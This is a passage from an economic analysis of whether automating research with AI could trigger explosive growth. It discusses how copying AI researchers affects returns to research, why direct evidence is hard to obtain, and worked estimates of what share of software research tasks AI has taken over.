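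The thresholds also assume an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks. With a lower elasticity, they hold only if machines keep taking over tasks fast enough, as the previous section explained.

### Do the estimates apply to AI researchers?

All these values of r describe research by people, and research by AI could have higher or lower returns. One reason to expect higher returns is that developers can copy AI systems without the drop in average ability that recruiting more people may cause. Erdil and Besiroglu add that a company can choose the version that performs best and run many copies of it.

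Copying could also lower λ. A thousand copies of the same system may produce the same ideas, whereas people with different training are more likely to try different approaches. But a company that controls all the copies can give each one a different problem, while rival human teams often race for the same patent. Which effect is larger is an empirical question. If duplication halves all three returns, the threshold for automation in every sector rises from 13% to 23% (last row of the sensitivity table).

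AI systems that absorb more of the literature than people can might also face a lower β (see the first section). But this would not help where a theory cannot advance without new data. Benjamin Jones gives the example of an AI that cannot test its theories without a larger particle accelerator, which would take years to build.

AI can also make human researchers less productive. Almeida and colleagues cite a study in which bioscientists spent more time checking data and supervising laboratory robots after AI arrived, and their work did not become simpler. They also warn that results can be unreliable, for instance when researchers test a system on data it was trained on. Such problems reduce the useful research that a given amount of AI labour produces, but they affect r only if they get worse as that labour grows.

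Ho and Whitfill doubt that the research equation holds far outside historical conditions, and that doubt applies here too. If research effort suddenly rose a thousandfold, a measured r that is accurate for the long run could still greatly overstate progress in the first six years.

Direct evidence on the returns to AI researchers is hard to obtain. In AI companies, staff, computing power and the use of AI tools have all grown together, so it is impossible to tell how much the AI tools contributed to faster progress. The same problem prevents economists from separating λ and β in US data. An experiment could avoid it by giving some teams more AI researchers without giving them more computing power for experiments.

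It is also unclear how close AI research is to the thresholds. Davidson and colleagues observe that AI companies increasingly use AI to speed up their own research, and by late 2026 AI systems write most of the code at the leading companies. But f_S could still be 50% or lower, because AI can write additional code without taking over any of the programmers' work. For example, if programmers write as much code as before and AI writes twice that amount, AI writes two thirds of the code.

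The automation share also weights each task by its cost, and research includes choosing experiments, interpreting results and deciding what to build, as well as writing code. Suppose writing code accounts for 30% of the cost of people's work in software research, and AI does 90% of the coding. Then f_S is 27%, or less if people spend time checking the code. With r_S at 1, this adds 0.27 to the loop gain, and growth would explode only if about 11% of tasks in each of the other three sectors were also automated.
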